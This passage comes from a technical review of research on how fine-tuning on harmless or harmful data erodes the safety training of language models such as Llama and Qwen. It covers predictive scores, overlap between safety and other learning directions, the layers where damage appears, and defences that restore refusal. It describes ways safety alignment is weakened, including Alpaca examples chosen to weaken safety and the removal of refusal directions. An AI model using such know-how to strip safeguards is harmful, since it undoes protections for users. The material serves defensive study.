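| GSM8K, 100 random problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 examples chosen to weaken safety | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Openly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

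With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the harmful and bad-advice datasets than for the harmless ones. But it didn't identify the selected Alpaca examples, which made Llama as harmful as the bad medical advice did. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suspect that the cause is intruder dimensions, which are strong new directions that LoRA can add to a weight matrix.

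The score also increases with the size of an update, even if the direction stays the same. Dividing by the squared size would show whether direction improves the prediction. The paper presents the score as a way to assess risk before fine-tuning, but it can only be computed afterward because it depends on $\Delta W$. Springer and colleagues didn't measure the coupling term, which they think takes too much computation, or check whether safety loss follows a fourth power.

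### Safety shares its directions with other learning

If safety had its own subspace, a developer could protect it by keeping later updates out of that subspace. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* looked for one in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It compared the developer's alignment update, from base to instruct model, with updates from further training on mathematics and on harmful answers. For each pair of updates, it measured the overlap between the subspaces formed by their strongest directions, using the measure Wang and colleagues used to compare SFT with DPO, extended to subspaces of different sizes. The overlap is 1 if one subspace contains the other and 0 if they are perpendicular.

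The overlap between alignment and harmful training was not the largest in any layer of any model, although one would expect them to share directions because they affect safety in opposite ways. In the main comparison, mathematics and harmful training overlapped most.

A shared starting point may explain some of this. The mathematics and harmful runs began from the same instruct model and used the same optimiser settings, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. But when the test was repeated in the same paper with base models fine-tuned on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with mathematics, even though the two had different starting points.

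The paper then kept only part of each later update. The table compares the strongest quarter of the alignment directions with a random quarter. Harmfulness is scored from 1 to 5.

| Model | Measure | Before | Whole update | Strongest quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Mathematics | 13% | 36% | 21% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Harmfulness | 2.80 | 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
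| Llama 2 7B | Mathematics | 20% | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmfulness | 1.74 | 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

The strongest directions accounted for more of both effects, which suggests they are good directions for changing the model's behaviour in general. In Llama 2, however, the gap between the strongest quarter and the random quarter was wider for harmfulness (36% against 10% of the rise) than for mathematics (40% against 30%). Safety may therefore be somewhat concentrated in that model's alignment directions without being separate from other learning. Removing these directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful data reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability.

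The findings held when the paper repeated the weight tests on its DPO version of Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 10,000 preference examples. (The paper shows the DPO results only as curves. Of the harmfulness scores for Llama 3.2 1B, 4.13 is that of the untuned base model, while 3.41 and 3.65 belong to the version trained with SFT on safe answers, before and after fine-tuning on contaminated data.)

The activations of harmful and mathematical prompts also overlapped heavily. Linear probes can still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, because a single direction can separate two groups while accounting for little of their overall variation. Similarly, adding or removing the refusal direction can still control refusal in a fixed model, even if that direction isn't exclusive to safety or stable under further training.

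This result may conflict with the curvature theory. If safety shares its main directions with ordinary learning, training may move along them from the first step, and initial orthogonality would then fail. Safety loss would grow with $t^2$ even without the coupling term. The conflict isn't certain, because the strongest directions of an update aren't necessarily the ones to which safety is most sensitive.

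The damage can occupy a small subspace. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* removed the two strongest directions from each matrix of a harmful update and brought refusal back to 76–100% in four models. Those updates came from short training of only the attention matrices. In Llama 3.1 8B, the repair recovered 99% of the original refusal rate in that setting, but 74% when the adapter also covered the MLPs and 35% when training ran for eight passes instead of three. The number of directions that hold the damage therefore depends on the fine-tuning, and one can't determine it from the original model.

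### A fragility score computed in advance

A useful predictor has to work before the later training happens. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, propose one that needs only activations from a tuned model and its base version:

$$\mathrm{GFS} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\ell}{L}\,|d_\ell|\,\big(1-|\cos(v_\ell, r_\ell)|\big)$$

At each layer, $v_\ell$ is a direction along which the tuned model's activations vary much more than the base model's. The term $d_\ell$ measures the distance between harmful and harmless prompts along $v_\ell$, in standard deviations, and $r_\ell$ is the refusal direction. The score is high when the prompts separate strongly, in late layers and along a direction other than the refusal direction, and a high score is supposed to mean that the model's safety is fragile.

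Lee and colleagues fine-tuned seven models with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. Among the models that were safe at the start, the one with the lowest score complied with the fewest harmful requests after training on 200 examples. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because with at most seven models in the comparison, a score unrelated to safety would have at least a one in seven chance of being lowest for that model.

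The formula favors models with more layers because its layer weights add up to $(L+1)/2$. A 48-layer model scores 48% higher than a 32-layer model with the same average separation at every relative depth. Dividing by the sum of the weights would fix that. It is also unclear why separation away from the refusal direction should make a model fragile, since a second way of detecting harmful requests might equally make it sturdier. And separation predicts refusal poorly. Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 separated harmful from harmless prompts by 2.71 standard deviations, not far below Llama 3.1 8B at 3.23, but *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* found that it refused only 16–18% of harmful requests.

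### Why studies find the damage at different depths

Which layers change when a model loses its safety training depends partly on the fine-tuning data. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmless examples from different fields and compared its representations using CKA. The changes that accompanied the loss of safety were concentrated in layers 28 to 32 for code and finance, but in layers 18 to 22 for medicine. They appeared within the first 50 to 250 steps. ASR rose from 4.5% to 81% after training on finance, but only to 14% after training on medicine.

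The average CKA stayed above 0.988, which the paper takes as a sign that the failure lies in the output and not in the representations. But CKA can miss changes that affect later layers, so the high score alone doesn't establish this. The paper also tested Representation Noising, the defence that had worked only when it could change the early layers. After training on harmless finance data, ASR was 88.5% with the defence and 81% without it, so whatever protection the early layers gave against harmful data didn't carry over.

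Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, found yet another location. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 harmless worked solutions, mainly in mathematics and code. The rate of harmful answers rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model. The table compares their results with the others.

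| Study | Later data | Measurement | Main location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 100 harmless instructions | Sharpness, and replacing one activation | Last layer of 32 |
| *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* | Code and finance | CKA | Layers 28–32 |
| *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* | Medicine | CKA | Layers 18–22 |
| Zhu and colleagues, 3B | Harmless reasoning | CKA change on harmful prompts, relative to harmless ones | Layers 20–26 of 36 |
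| Zhu and colleagues, 7B | Harmless reasoning | Same | Layers 15–19 of 28 |
| *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* | 100 harmful examples | Replacing activations at every token | Around layer 15 of 32 |

The choice of measurement probably accounts for much of the spread. Billa found that changes in representations tend to grow towards the output whatever the training data. Zhu and colleagues divided the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones, which removes much of that trend, and the ratio peaked nearer the middle of the network.

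The way researchers replace activations also matters. Guo and colleagues replaced the activation at a single position. When the replacement is in a middle layer, later attention blocks still read damaged activations from the rest of the prompt and may undo the repair, so the effect will tend to appear late. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* replaced the activations at every token, so later layers had no damaged activations to read. It also defined recovery depth as the earliest layer where replacement restores half of the refusals, rather than the layer with the largest effect. The two procedures could therefore give different depths for the same model.

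The later training also differed. Guo and colleagues trained every weight, so damage could arise in the MLP down projections. The main runs in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* trained only the attention matrices, so they couldn't change those projections.

There is more agreement about what the model loses. After the reasoning training, a linear probe still identified harmful requests with 98% accuracy, but a probe for whether the model would refuse did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. This fits the routing account, although the representations changed most clearly well before the last layers.

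Zhu and colleagues tried to prevent the damage by penalising movement along a safety direction in the layers where the change had peaked. In the 7B model, this lowered the rate of harmful answers to 11.3%. In the 3B model, it suppressed the movement in those layers but didn't restore safety, because the activations still shifted in layers outside the penalty. Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 lowered the rate to 10.0%, the same as before the reasoning training. The damage didn't appear in Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 3 4B or Ministral 3 3B when reasoning ability was preserved, so the layers that mattered in the two smaller Qwen models may not be the ones that matter in other models.
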